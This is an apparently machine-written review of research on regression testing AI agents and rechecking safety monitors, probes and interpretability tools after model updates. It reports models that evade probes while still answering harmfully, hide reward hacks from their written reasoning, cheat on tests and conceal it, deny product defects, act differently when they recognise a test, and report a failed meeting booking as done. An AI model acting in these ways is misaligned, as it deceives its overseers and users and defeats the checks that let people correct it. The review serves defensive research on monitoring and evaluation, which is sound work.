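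They chose their thresholds by intuition and leave open how to set them properly. A gate that requires at least 95 successes in 100 runs would block an agent with a true success rate of 96% about 21% of the time, and let through one with a true rate of 93% about 29% of the time. With only five runs, even a perfect score is compatible with a failure rate of 45%. A gate on a small category can catch large failures, but it can't reliably enforce a success rate like 95%.

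### Testing groups of related cases

An overall score for 500 test cases hides what has changed, and the 500 separate results are noisy. *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) looks for regressions in groups of 5 to 19 related cases instead. The paper tests this on mini-swe-agent, an open-source programming agent, using 500 real software problems with known fixes.

First, the old version of the agent attempts every problem. CASPER takes ten measurements from the log of each attempt, such as the share of turns the agent spent testing its work and how often it re-edited the same file. A search program then groups problems that have similar measurements and mostly the same outcome. After a change, the new version attempts one to four problems from each group. CASPER uses these attempts to predict which groups the new version does worse on, so developers can fully test those groups first.

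Muse and colleagues also ran every problem on the new versions, to see where the regressions really were:

| Change | Problems solved before | Problems solved after | Groups with more failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral Small 2 replaced by Kimi K2 Thinking | 56.4% | 63.4% | 13 of 52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 replaced by Opus 4.5 | 71.4% | 76.8% | 7 of 52 |
| New instructions on when and how to submit work | 56.4% | 50.6% | 28 of 52 |
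| Agent sends commands as tool calls instead of text | 37.8% | 62.4% | 12 of 60 |

The last change raised the success rate by almost 25 points, and a fifth of the groups still had more failures than before.

Some of that is probably luck, since one extra failure is enough for a group to count as worse. CASPER also puts problems together partly because the old version solved them all, so those groups can only stay the same or get worse. Rerunning an unchanged agent would probably make a few of them look worse too, although Muse and colleagues reduced the randomness by setting the models' temperature to zero.

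In all four cases, testing in CASPER's ranked order found the worse groups earlier than testing in random order, with an advantage of 8% to 49% on a score that rewards finding them early. The gain was 8–34% with one attempt per group and 37–46% with four. But four attempts in each of 52 groups means 208 runs, about two-fifths as many as testing everything would take. Random order is also a weak baseline.

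The evidence covers one agent doing one kind of work. Muse and colleagues expect other uses to need their own measurements, and one of the ten current measurements relies on knowing the correct fix. A shop whose agent handles refunds might measure how often the agent looks up an order or how many messages it sends before acting.

### Checking the sequence of tool calls

Judging an agent's final reply often takes a person or another model, but ordinary code can run structural tests, which check the steps the agent took. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (Kohl, Kruse and colleagues, 2026) describes how teams at BMW and Amazon Web Services record these steps and check which tools the agent called, with what inputs and, where it matters, in what order.

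In one BMW test, a driver gives a new phone number and asks the agent to update the account. The test passes if the agent looks up the customer and then calls the update tool with the right number. The wording of the reply doesn't matter, so the developers can reuse the test in German or Chinese by translating the driver's message. Another agent helps engineers find the cause of cloud failures. To pass its test, the agent must study the system's architecture before reading the error logs, because many services produce similar errors and an agent that relies on the logs alone can blame the wrong one.

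A scripted stand-in can also replace the model. The BMW developers use one to steer a conversation to the point they want to test, then let the real model take over. After a small change, they can test only the changed part and its connections. Kohl and colleagues report easier debugging and earlier detection of faults, but they have no measured comparison with teams that work without structural tests.

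Tests in which every model reply comes from a script are useful for checking changes to tools and the control loop. A change of model calls for live runs, because scripted tests will pass exactly as before, whatever the new model would have done.

The shop's test has to add up all payments on the order, because a test that only capped each refund at $100 would have the same gap as the retired rule R01. The shop should require a particular sequence of steps only where the contract needs one, such as looking up earlier refunds before paying.

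### Rerunning part of a recorded failure

Real failures make good tests, but they are hard to repeat. Running the May model again on a $140 refund would usually produce an escalation instead of the two payments that caused the trouble. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) records the inputs and outputs each time an agent calls the model, calls a tool or decides where to go next. Developers can later replay the run from this record while running chosen steps live with new code. Chawla and Koul call this cut-point replay.

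In one incident, an agent used an order's identification number as the refund amount. The repaired refund tool caps the amount. The replay takes the model's original request from the record, so the tool receives the same absurd amount as before. The tool then runs live, followed by the model's next step, and the test passes if the cap stops the payment.

Chawla and Koul built six such incidents, including a share sale of the wrong size and the deletion of a production file. In each one, the faulty tool failed the test, while the repaired tool and a version with a harmless edit both passed. When they played back every step from the record, all three versions failed, because the tool's code never ran and the playback always reproduced the recorded mistake.

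They also introduced 192 small faults into the repaired tools, one at a time, to see whether the tests would detect them. Cut-point tests caught 51, and full playback caught none. Of the 141 undetected faults, 31 altered only details that the tests are designed not to check, such as a status label. The other 110 did not change the tool's decision on the recorded input, so no test built from that recording could have caught them. For example, if a fault raised the refund cap from $100 to $130, the tool would still refuse a recorded request for $140. None of the 141 let the recorded unsafe action through, but they might allow an unsafe action on a different request.

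The refund shop could use this method to test a new check in the control loop that adds up all the payments on an order. The developers would replay the May model's two recorded requests for $70 and run the check live, so they wouldn't have to wait for the model to repeat its mistake. A replay can test a change only if the changed part runs live. This one wouldn't show whether the September model splits refunds, because the requests would still be the May model's.

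Recording takes little time, at 23 microseconds per step in Chawla and Koul's measurements. The replay also stops with an error if the agent takes a recorded step more or fewer times than before, though it can miss a change in the order of steps. The evidence is otherwise limited, because all six incidents are short and Chawla and Koul wrote them together with their repairs and tests. The incidents also use simulated models, so the results show that the mechanism works but not how well it would work with a real model or a long run.

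### What a pass leaves open

Nobody knows what share of an agent's possible behaviour a test set covers. For ordinary code, developers can count the lines that their tests run, and the BMW team measured 96% coverage for its driver assistant with a similar count. But that figure describes the program around the model. The model could still respond badly to a request that nobody thought to test, even if the tests had already run every line of code involved. Chishti and colleagues list the lack of any comparable measure for prompts as an open problem. Many kinds of test missed the Claude Code fault in idle sessions for much the same reason.

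Adding cases from live use helps, but the test set keeps growing because, under Song's rule, a past failure stays in it unless a formal review retires it. Running 200 cases five times on two versions already takes 2,000 runs. That may be reasonable when a team switches to a new model, but not when it edits its prompt several times a day. Running only some of the tests saves money but risks leaving out the one that would have failed, so the shop might test a few cases after each edit and run the full set once a week.

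Models may also recognise a test and behave more carefully than they would with real customers. Tests often contain clues, such as the customer in the BMW test, who is called John Doe and has a phone number that starts with 555. Realistic customers based on past conversations, with the personal details changed, would provide fewer clues. Developers can also compare test runs with live logs. If the agent escalates 12% of requests in tests but 7% of similar ones in live use, it may be recognising the tests, or the test cases may be harder than they look.

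## Whether knowledge of a model's internals survives an update

If a model behaves better in tests than with real customers, its answers alone may not reveal the difference. Some developers therefore also study the computation inside the model. But their findings come from one set of weights, and an update changes those weights.

As a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, called an activation, which is often a few thousand numbers long. A probe is a small classifier that uses activations to detect one property, such as whether a request is harmful. The simplest type, a linear probe, multiplies each number in the activation x by a learned weight from a list w, adds up the results and a learned constant b, and raises an alarm when the total, w·x + b, passes a threshold. Probes take little extra compute because the model produces the activations anyway.

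A sparse autoencoder helps researchers who don't yet know which property to look for. It learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and describes each activation as a combination of a few of them. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, give the standard form:

f = σ(W_E x + b_E),  x̂ = W_D f + b_D

Here f lists how strongly each feature is active, σ is a function that sets weak signals to zero, and x̂ is the activation rebuilt from the features. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁, which penalises inaccurate rebuilding and the use of many features at once. Researchers then work out what a feature represents by reading the texts that activate it most.

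Probes and features both depend on where a model stores information, and an update can change that even if the model keeps the information. Suppose activations had only two numbers, with harmful requests at (2, 0) and harmless ones at (−2, 0). A probe that checks whether the first number is positive would always be right. If an update moves the harmful requests to (0, 2) and the harmless ones to (0, −2), the model still separates them as well as before, but the first number is zero for both, so the probe labels every request harmless. It gives no error message, so developers won't notice unless they test it.

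### Frozen probes after twelve updates

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, measured how often probes fail in this way by training linear probes on two open-weight models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, and running them unchanged on updated versions of the same models. Each probe monitored for one of four things: harmful requests, personal information, high-stakes situations, or whether a request was unsafe or only sounded unsafe. Duan calls the last of these the refusal-compliance monitor.

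Five of the twelve updates used quantisation, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits so that it needs less memory. The other seven used fine-tuning, which trains the model further on new examples. Duan fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small add-on called an adapter and leaves the original weights unchanged. Three adapters taught the models to follow instructions, refuse unsafe requests or remove personal information, and Duan tested each one both as a separate add-on and merged into the weights. The remaining update used QLoRA to train a safety adapter on a quantised model.

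Duan trained five probes at each of six layers, each on a different sample of the data. This makes 2 × 4 × 12 × 6 × 5 = 2,880 combinations, which Duan calls cells. No public versions of Gemma existed for three of the quantisation methods, so Duan completed 2,520 of them.

The score is AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. Duan counted a loss of at least 0.05 as a large drop and a final score below 0.70 as a failure.

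| Update | Cells | Median change in AUC | Large drops | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation with INT8 or NF4 | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Quantisation of weights only (GPTQ, AWQ) | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantisation of weights and activations (W8A8) | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA, separate adapter | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged adapter | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
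| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Of the 768 large drops, 752 followed fine-tuning. Duan's explanation is that engineers design quantisation to preserve a model's outputs, which often preserves its activations too, while fine-tuning has no such constraint.

The contrast is too large to be an accident, but the exact percentages are less certain than one might expect from 2,520 cells. Merging an adapter changes almost nothing, and the separate and merged versions spoiled nearly the same probes, so the fine-tuning results come from only eight trained adapters, four for each model. However, Duan trained the safety adapter with three random seeds and found similar damage each time.

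Some monitors were much more fragile than others. Across all updates, large drops affected 57.1% of cells for personal information, 35.9% for harmful requests, 21.0% for high-stakes situations and 7.9% for refusal-compliance. These averages include the quantised models, so they understate the effect of fine-tuning. At most 16 of the personal-information monitor's 360 large drops can have come from quantisation, so at least 344 of its 420 fine-tuning cells, or more than 80%, had large drops.

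A developer can't work out which probes need checking just from the topic of the new training data. Two of the seven fine-tuning updates changed how the models handled personal information, which probably explains part of the damage to the monitor for that behaviour. But the safety adapter changed how the models refused requests, and the refusal-compliance monitor stayed comparatively stable.

A small fall in AUC can also come with a larger practical loss. A deployed monitor has to keep false alarms rare, or people will stop reading its alerts. With false alarms held at 1%, the share of harmful requests that the probes caught fell by a median of 10 percentage points, although the median fall in AUC was only 0.024. In a small check of 12 cells, AUC fell more for probes that read the model's response (0.082) than for those that read the end of the prompt (0.030). This could matter for agents,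 because their riskiest moments often come while writing a tool call.

### Repairing a probe without new labels

In most cases the information was still in the activations but had moved, as in the two-number example. New probes that Duan trained on the updated activations in 42 cells recovered a median of 98.1% of the lost performance. After an update, a model usually still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, but the particular direction that had marked the harmful ones often no longer did so.

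Training a new probe requires labelled examples, but Duan found a cheaper repair. It has three steps:

1. Run the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models and save both sets of activations.
2. For each layer, fit a map A that turns a new activation into an approximation of the old one.
3. Apply A to every new activation before the old probe reads it, so that the probe computes w·(Ax) + b.

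In a separate set of 216 cells, 105 didn't need repair, and this method repaired the other 111. A cell counted as repaired if it recovered at least half of the lost AUC or scored above 0.70, a lenient standard that the actual scores exceeded. Personal-information probes, which originally scored 0.855, returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, and harmfulness probes slightly exceeded their original score. When Duan fitted the map to mismatched pairs of activations, performance got much worse, so the repair depends on matching the two models' activations for the same prompt.

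A team can make this repair only if it has kept the old model or at least its saved activations. It still needs some labelled examples to check that the repaired probe works. A safety argument that relies on a monitor needs that check after every fine-tuning.

Duan also trained a predictor to estimate which probes an update would damage, using only information available beforehand, such as the type of update and the layout of the original activations. For types of update missing from its training data, its ranking correlated at 0.72 with the actual losses, compared with 0.58 for the best simple lookup table. Its advantage was smaller on a model missing from its training data. Duan recommends using these predictions to decide what to test first, not to skip testing.

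Both models in the study are small, and all the probes are linear. Duan tested single prompts, not long runs with tools, and built the high-stakes examples from templates. A provider's new release can also involve far larger changes than adding an adapter. The results strongly support rechecking probes after fine-tuning, but the reported rates may not apply to the large models behind most commercial agents.

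Using the probe to train the new version creates another danger. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability (2026)* reports that when a model was trained to satisfy a frozen harmfulness probe, its activations soon moved to the side the probe classifies as safe, but the model still gave harmful answers. Updating the probe throughout training reduced the harmful answers, and a new probe could still detect harmfulness afterwards. Developers who inherit a probe therefore need to know whether anyone has trained the model against it.

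### Probes that work on another model

Duan's repair assumes that the old and new models have the same architecture. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, tried to build probes that work even when the architectures differ.

The method describes a model's activations by their relation to a fixed set of 300 or 600 examples, called anchors, which both models process. For a new request, it joins the activations from all of a model's layers into one list and measures the angle between that list and the list for each anchor. This gives one number per anchor, whatever the size of the model, so a probe trained on these numbers from one model can run on another without new labels. It's a little like giving a location by its distance from known landmarks, which still works if the map's coordinates change.

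Bakker and Louizos report how much of a probe's advantage over guessing remains after it is transferred to another model. For predicting whether a model will solve a maths problem, a probe trained on that same model scored 81.8 on a scale where guessing scores 50, and a transferred probe scored 78.0. The transferred probe therefore kept (78.0 − 50) / (81.8 − 50), or about 88%, of the advantage. The share was 85% for detecting unsafe answers and 91% for predicting the correct answer to trivia questions. Ordinary probes moved between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B did no better than chance, even though those models have the same number of layers and the same activation size.

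Some complete failures are not visible in the averages. On GPT-OSS-20B, a transferred maths probe scored 52.4, while a probe trained on that model scored about 78.5. Probes for unsafe answers also transferred poorly to GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma-3-12B on one dataset, but those models gave so few unsafe answers that the estimates are rough. The probes would still have produced scores in each case, and only labelled examples could have shown that the scores were worthless.

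Portable probes are still useful for ordinary updates. Bakker and Louizos repeated part of Duan's experiment on two Qwen models and found that anchored probes held up better than standard ones under both quantisation and fine-tuning. A company could also use a transferred probe as a stopgap in the first days after changing models, while it collects labels for a proper test.

### Whether features keep their meaning

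Sparse autoencoders take much more computing power to train than probes, so researchers would like to reuse them. The evidence again differs between compression and fine-tuning.

Gupte and colleagues removed half of the weights from the main components of two small models, GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B. Autoencoders trained on the original models worked almost as well on the reduced models as autoencoders trained specifically for them. But Duan cites other work in which compression damaged features even though the model predicted text as well as before.

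Fine-tuning has a larger effect, which a comparison of raw activations can miss. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning (Chopra, 2026)* fine-tuned copies of Gemma 3 1B on four tasks and compared their activations before and after. On a scale where 1 means an identical direction, the similarity of the raw activations never fell below 0.96. But when the same activations were passed through an autoencoder trained on the original model, the similarity of the active features fell as low as 0.557, in a late layer of the copy trained on logical inference. In an early layer of that copy, it was 0.874.

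The two measurements are compatible. Large parts of an activation may hardly change, and these dominate the raw comparison. The autoencoder sets every feature below a threshold to zero, so a slight shift can switch a feature on or off. A team that checked only the raw activations might wrongly conclude that its old description of the model still applied.

Chopra used one small model and 100 or fewer test examples per task. The result shows that the autoencoder now represents the same texts differently, but not whether the old feature labels are wrong. Checking a label would require looking again at which texts activate the feature and testing how the feature affects the model's behaviour.

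### Comparing two versions with a crosscoder

Model diffing avoids some of this work by looking for differences between two models instead of analysing the new one from scratch. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compare it to version control, which lets programmers review an edit without rereading the whole program. Diffing may also find changes that no existing test covers. Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest it could have revealed the flattery in OpenAI's GPT-4o update before release, though nobody has tested this.

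A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that learns one dictionary for two models. For an old and a new version, it works as follows:

1. Both models process the same text, giving activations a from the old one and b from the new one.
2. The crosscoder encodes both, averages the results and keeps only the strongest features: z = TopK(½(E_old a + E_new b)).
3. It rebuilds each activation from the same features, using a separate decoder for each model: â = D_old z and b̂ = D_new z.
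4. Training adjusts the encoders and decoders until both reconstructions are accurate.
5. Researchers then compare how much each decoder uses a feature. If d_old and d_new are the feature's entries in the two decoders, the new model's share is R = ‖d_new‖ / (‖d_old‖ + ‖d_new‖).

A share near 0.5 means both models use the feature, while a share near 1 means it belongs almost entirely to the new one. To find out what such a feature does, researchers read the texts that activate it. They also steer the model, by adding the feature to its activations or subtracting it, and watch how the answers change.

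Standard crosscoders tend to miss small changes. Most of what they have to rebuild is common to both models, so they spend their few active features on that, and leaving out a rare new behaviour barely affects the reconstruction error. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, changed the training to correct this. Their version sets aside 80% of the dictionary for features that the models don't share. It also includes answers written by each model in the training text, since those are likely to contain the differences, and it adds a further penalty:

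‖(b − a) − (D_new − D_old) z_Δ‖²

Here z_Δ contains only the unshared features, so the crosscoder has to use them to predict the difference between the two activations.

Kassem and colleagues tested this on ten models that other researchers had given an unusual trait. Two treated false facts as true, one withheld a secret word, one favored cats after training on lists of numbers, and six gave harmful advice after training on a narrow set of bad examples. Delta-Crosscoder found features that affected the trait in all ten models. An earlier variant found them in six, and two standard crosscoders found them in four or five.

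The cake-baking model had learned in training the false claim that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F. The original model correctly disagreed with this claim, but endorsed it when Kassem and colleagues added one such feature to its activations. They also compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B to check whether the method would report differences that didn't exist. The features set aside for differences all had shares between 0.492 and 0.506, so none stood out.

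The paper reports no false positives among the ten models, by which it means cases where a method finds nothing useful. Most people would call these misses. Kassem and colleagues also say that often only the highest-ranked of the three features they examined affected behaviour. A developer would still need to test each candidate feature by steering before relying on it.

The test models may also be unusually easy cases. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences (2025)* describes a much simpler method, which averages the difference between the two models' activations over the first few tokens of random web text. In models trained on a single topic, this average often reveals the topic. An AI agent given this information was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the training as agents that could only chat with the models. Delta-Crosscoder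 matched this method approximately overall, but did worse on the model with a preference for cats.

Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of these traces. A commercial update usually involves training on many topics, so it probably looks more like the mixed case. Ten successes out of ten are good evidence that crosscoders can find a narrow change, but weaker evidence that they would find the important change among thousands in a real release.

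Crosscoders can also compare models with different architectures. Jiralerspong and Bricken found a feature in Qwen3-8B that controlled how closely its answers followed the Chinese Communist Party's positions, and one in GPT-OSS-20B that made it refuse to reproduce copyrighted text. Their version reserves part of the dictionary for each model. In a synthetic test with known answers, it found more of the true differences than standard crosscoders, but usually also raised more false alarms. They think this is a good trade for a safety audit, where missing a real difference is worse than checking a false one. A small team that changes its model every few months may not have time to check them all.

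### When comparing the answers is enough

A developer can also ask a language model to compare what two versions write. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on both versions' answers to the same 1,000 prompts from real conversations. A language model listed the differences between each pair of answers, and software grouped similar differences. The language model turned each group into a hypothesis, such as that the new version uses more tables. Another 500 prompts showed how often each hypothesis applied and whether it picked out the right version.

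Kempf and colleagues compared this with a method that passes the answers through a separate model with a sparse autoencoder. The two methods' hypotheses were about equally accurate and applied about equally often. The language model's hypotheses were easier to use because they described tables and harmful advice where the autoencoder's described vertical bars and connecting words. Only the language model detected that one fine-tuned version's average answer had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68.

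Both methods found undocumented differences between two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Kempf and colleagues confirmed by counting that the share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%, and the share with equations from 5.2% to 11.1%. Developers who rent a model can make this kind of comparison even though they can't see its activations.

Neither method reads the activations of the models being compared, so the study doesn't show that crosscoders are unnecessary. Reading activations might have helped with one test model, which had learned to assume that its user was a woman but never said so in its answers to these prompts. Both methods missed the assumption and reported only side effects of the training, such as shorter answers.

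It makes sense to compare answers first, since that takes less effort, and to add a crosscoder when the weights are available and a hidden change would be serious. For both methods, prompts taken from the agent's own work are better than general conversations, which are unlikely to reveal, for example, a change in how the agent handles a failed tool call.

### Written reasoning can become less informative

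People can read an agent's written reasoning, often called its chain of thought, without a probe. Companies also use language models to monitor it for signs of misbehaviour. Researchers call a model's reasoning monitorable if it lets a monitor predict what the model will do. An update can reduce monitorability while the reasoning still looks normal.

The small Google training run described earlier, in which the share of reward hacks left out of the reasoning more than tripled, is a clear example. Dragan and Popa (2026) explain in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that Google had accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacks to the model's written reasoning. In the passage Cheng quotes from Google's safety report, words associated with cheating became 61% rarer in relative terms, while signs of cheating in the solutions became 26% more common. A team that counted only the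 words would have wrongly concluded that the model was cheating much less.

In a comparable run without the penalty, the model mentioned its shortcuts at a roughly constant rate, so the penalty probably caused the decline, although one pair of small runs can't show how large the effect would be elsewhere. The reasoning remained useful, since it still mentioned almost two-thirds of the shortcuts at the end. Google uses the case to explain why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

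Developers can also learn too late what a version was capable of. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling its written reasoning, and still scores higher on this than all current models. Nobody knew this at its release, because the benchmark that measures it didn't exist yet. A model with this ability doesn't necessarily use it to hide anything, but anyone who had relied on its reasoning had another reason for caution that they didn't know about.

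### Training a model to reason more openly

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, tried to restore reasoning that had become less informative. They reward a model when its reasoning says something specific about the output that follows. For each prompt x, the model makes several attempts, each with reasoning z and an output o. The reward for one attempt is

r = (1/|o|) × [log P(o | x, z) − log(average of P(o | x, zₖ) over all attempts k)]

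where |o| is the length of the output. If the output is equally likely after the reasoning from any attempt, the reward is zero. A vague plan to "write a function that solves this" would earn little, because it fits a real solution as well as a program that cheats.

The training concentrates on the least informative reasoning, so that a model can't raise its average by improving reasoning that is already clear. It also limits how far the model can change the output it produces from a given piece of reasoning, which makes it harder to invent a private code. The training doesn't use a monitor, so the model has no particular monitor to learn to fool.

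Anwar and colleagues tested the method on three models after earlier training had damaged their reasoning. One was a small coding model that had learned to pass the visible tests by cheating and to hide this from a monitor. Restoration reduced its cheating from 86.3% of attempts to 26.6%, and raised the share of cheating that the monitor caught from 1.4% to 37.4%. False alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. Rewarding the model solely for longer reasoning brought the share caught to only 3.9%.

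Another was a customer-service model that had learned from invented documents to deny product defects and conceal its reasons. When a product had a defect, the model denied it 55.6% of the time before restoration and 24.5% afterwards. The monitor caught 39.5% of these denials before restoration and 93.1% afterwards. Restoration worked less well on a model trained to keep its reasoning short. On science questions, it recovered 56% of the lost monitorability while keeping 80% of the saving in length, but on competition maths it recovered only 24%.

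The method changes the model's behaviour as well as revealing it. The coding model cheated less after restoration, mainly because it produced different reasoning that led to honest solutions. The restored model is therefore a new version that needs its own behavioural tests. Since restoration is a form of fine-tuning, Duan's results suggest that a team using it to recover one source of evidence could also put its existing probes out of date.

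Anwar and colleagues don't yet know whether the improvement would survive further training or hold up in a model that tried to evade monitoring. Extending the method to agents would also take a lot of computation, because it has to sample and score many alternative continuations of a long run. For now, it looks safer to avoid putting training pressure on the reasoning than to rely on repairing it later.

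### Anthropic's new priorities

For years, the main goal of Anthropic's interpretability team was to understand a model's mechanisms fully, by breaking the model into interpretable components and describing how they interact. In December 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced that the team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) had described a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier.

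Part of the reason is that models' written reasoning may be becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic also needs to explain real incidents in which its models behaved badly, and this often depends on knowing what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

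According to Lindsey, a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, and translating internal activity into text is more promising. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one way to do this. One language model turns an activation into a written description, and another tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards accurate rebuilding, so the description has to carry information about the activation. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used the method to find cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

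The training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true, so a fluent description can mislead. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with other methods. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but Lindsey says they aren't yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

These translators also depend on the model they were built for. Both halves start as copies of that model and learn from its activations, so a new version may need a new translator, or at least require the old one to be checked again. A team can repeat this procedure for each version, which is its advantage over a complete account of the mechanisms. Claude Opus went through four releases in the 185 days that Han studied, so a team that took a year to explain one of them in full would finish long after customers had switched to a newer release.

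Deeper research can still be useful. Bakker and Louizos found that different models often organise information in similar ways, and crosscoders find many features that two models share. General knowledge of these similarities could outlast any single version, but so far the only way to find out whether it applies to a new model is to test it there. Someone who inherits an explanation of an older model's internals can use it to decide where to look in the new one.

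## Agents that change themselves through memory, skills and code

Developers usually know when they are switching to a new model, but an agent that saves notes can start behaving differently at any time. For example, once the refund agent has noted that a supervisor approved $150 for a regular customer, it may treat that customer differently even though the shop's release manifest has not changed.

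Not everything an agent writes changes the agent. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) draws the line at changes that persist into how the agent solves later tasks. A programming agent that fixes a bug has only done its job, but if it saves its method and uses it again next week, it has changed itself. The refund agent could do this in five ways:

| What changes | Example | How visible | How reversible |
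|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | It saves the note about the $150 approval | People can read the note, but can't see how much it will influence later decisions | Deleting one note is easy, but other notes may already build on it |
| Skills | It saves a script that looks up an order and pays a refund | People can read and test the script | Easy, with the same problem of notes that build on it |
| Instructions | It rewrites a line of its own prompt | Comparing two versions shows the edit | Restoring the text is easy, but the old behaviour may not return |
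| Scaffold code | It adds a step that ranks several draft replies | People can read the code, though its effects need testing | Easy if the shop keeps every version |
| Model weights | Its conversations become training data | Only tests of behaviour show the effect | Only by going back to an earlier copy of the model |

The judgements about memory, instructions and weights come from Tallam's *Layered Mutability* (2026). *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also contrasts the scaffold with the weights. A developer can easily undo a bad prompt edit, but a regression trained into the weights is very hard to trace. Training an agent on its own successful runs can also favour average cases and lose the rare methods it had found for recovering from errors.

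Tallam combines these properties into a score for how hard a layer of the agent is to govern:

g = μc(1 − r) / (o + ε)

Here μ is how often the layer changes, c is how strongly it affects behaviour, r is how reversible it is and o is how easily people can observe it, all on a scale from 0 to 1. The small constant ε prevents division by zero. With Tallam's illustrative values, the agent's description of itself scores 0.02, memory 0.61 and weights 0.90. The self-description changes most often, but people can read it and restore it. These values are guesses rather than measurements, but the formula can still show how a design choice would affect the score. For example, if a shop kept snapshots that raised the reversibility of memory from 0.35 to 0.95, the score for memory would fall from 0.61 to about 0.05.

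### Restoring the instructions but keeping the memory

Tallam tested whether an agent returns to its old behaviour when someone restores its original self-description but leaves its memory unchanged. The original description told the model, GPT-4.1-mini, to be careful and open about uncertainty. An edited version told it to be decisive and keep caveats to a minimum. Under the edited version, the agent received five messages from users who wanted quick, confident answers and could save what it learned from them.

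The agent then gave advice on five ambiguous problems, such as whether to approve a contract with one vague clause. A second model, GPT-4.1, scored the answers from 1 to 7:

| Agent | Decisive style | Match with its current description |
|---|---|---|
| Original description, no memory | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited description, no memory | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited description, with memory | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Original description restored, memory kept | 5.4 | 3.6 |

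The edit had moved the decisive-style score from 2.0 to 7.0, and after the restoration it was still at 5.4. The share of the shift that remained was therefore

(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 3.4 / 5.0 = 0.68

Tallam calls this the hysteresis ratio, after the physics term for the dependence of a system's state on its past. A developer who read the restored description and expected a careful agent would have been mostly wrong.

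The exact figure deserves little weight because it rests on five tasks, one older model family and a model as judge. The experiment also had no control agent that received the same five messages but kept its original description. One of those messages asked the agent to remember that "speed and momentum matter more than completeness", which might have made any agent more decisive. Some of the 68% may therefore come from the users' requests rather than the edit.

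A second test used GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 on ten tasks, without a judge. Tallam measured how far the meaning of each answer had moved from the original agent's answer. After the restoration, the answers were still about 80% as far from the original agent's as they had been before. But the memory in this test was 50 unrelated technical questions and answers, and editing the description without adding any memory moved the answers about as far. Almost any change to the context might move them this much, and Tallam accepts that the test can't distinguish this from a lasting effect of memory.

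Both tests stored memory as text outside the model. Tallam points out that restoring the description and clearing the memory would give the model the same input as at the start. The old behaviour should then return, apart from random variation. A rollback that covers memory should therefore work for an agent like this one, but not for one whose conversations have already been used for training.

### When good experience goes out of date

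A memory can also become harmful because something outside the agent changes. Xu, Yin and colleagues tested this in *Experience Rot* (2026) with a small calendar, task list and mail service, each of which had two versions that differed in one detail. An agent completed one task successfully and then received another of the same kind, either on the same version or, without warning, on the other one. A comparison group had no earlier task. The researchers ran 12,624 episodes with six models and excluded 136 of the episodes.

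In one run, the agent listed a meeting's participants in a field called "attendees", as the calendar service required. The service then renamed the field "guests", and the tool definition the agent received for its next task showed the new name. The agent still wrote "attendees". The service accepted the request, ignored the unknown field and stored a meeting with no participants, and the agent told the user that it had scheduled the meeting.

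The effect of experience depended on whether it was still valid:

| Documentation | No experience | Valid experience | Outdated experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete | 63% | 100% | 23% |
| Complete | 88–100% | 100% | 26–49% |

Incomplete documentation might say that a task's priority is a number from 1 to 4 without saying which end is the highest. Agents without experience had to guess. For example, they were right every time when January was month 1, but only 40% of the time when it was month 0. Experienced agents relied on what the user's earlier request had said the numbers meant, which they could not look up, so their fall to 23% is fairly understandable. The results with complete documentation are better evidence that experience stops agents from checking, because agents with outdated experience succeeded only 49% of the time even when the tool definition gave the new field name.

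Agents with no experience searched the documentation in 70% of runs when the meaning of a number had changed, and in every run when only the documentation listed the fields. Agents with experience searched it in at most 6% of runs. One of them noticed that a field had disappeared from the tool's definition but reasoned, "The tool accepted duration_minutes before. I'll do the same."

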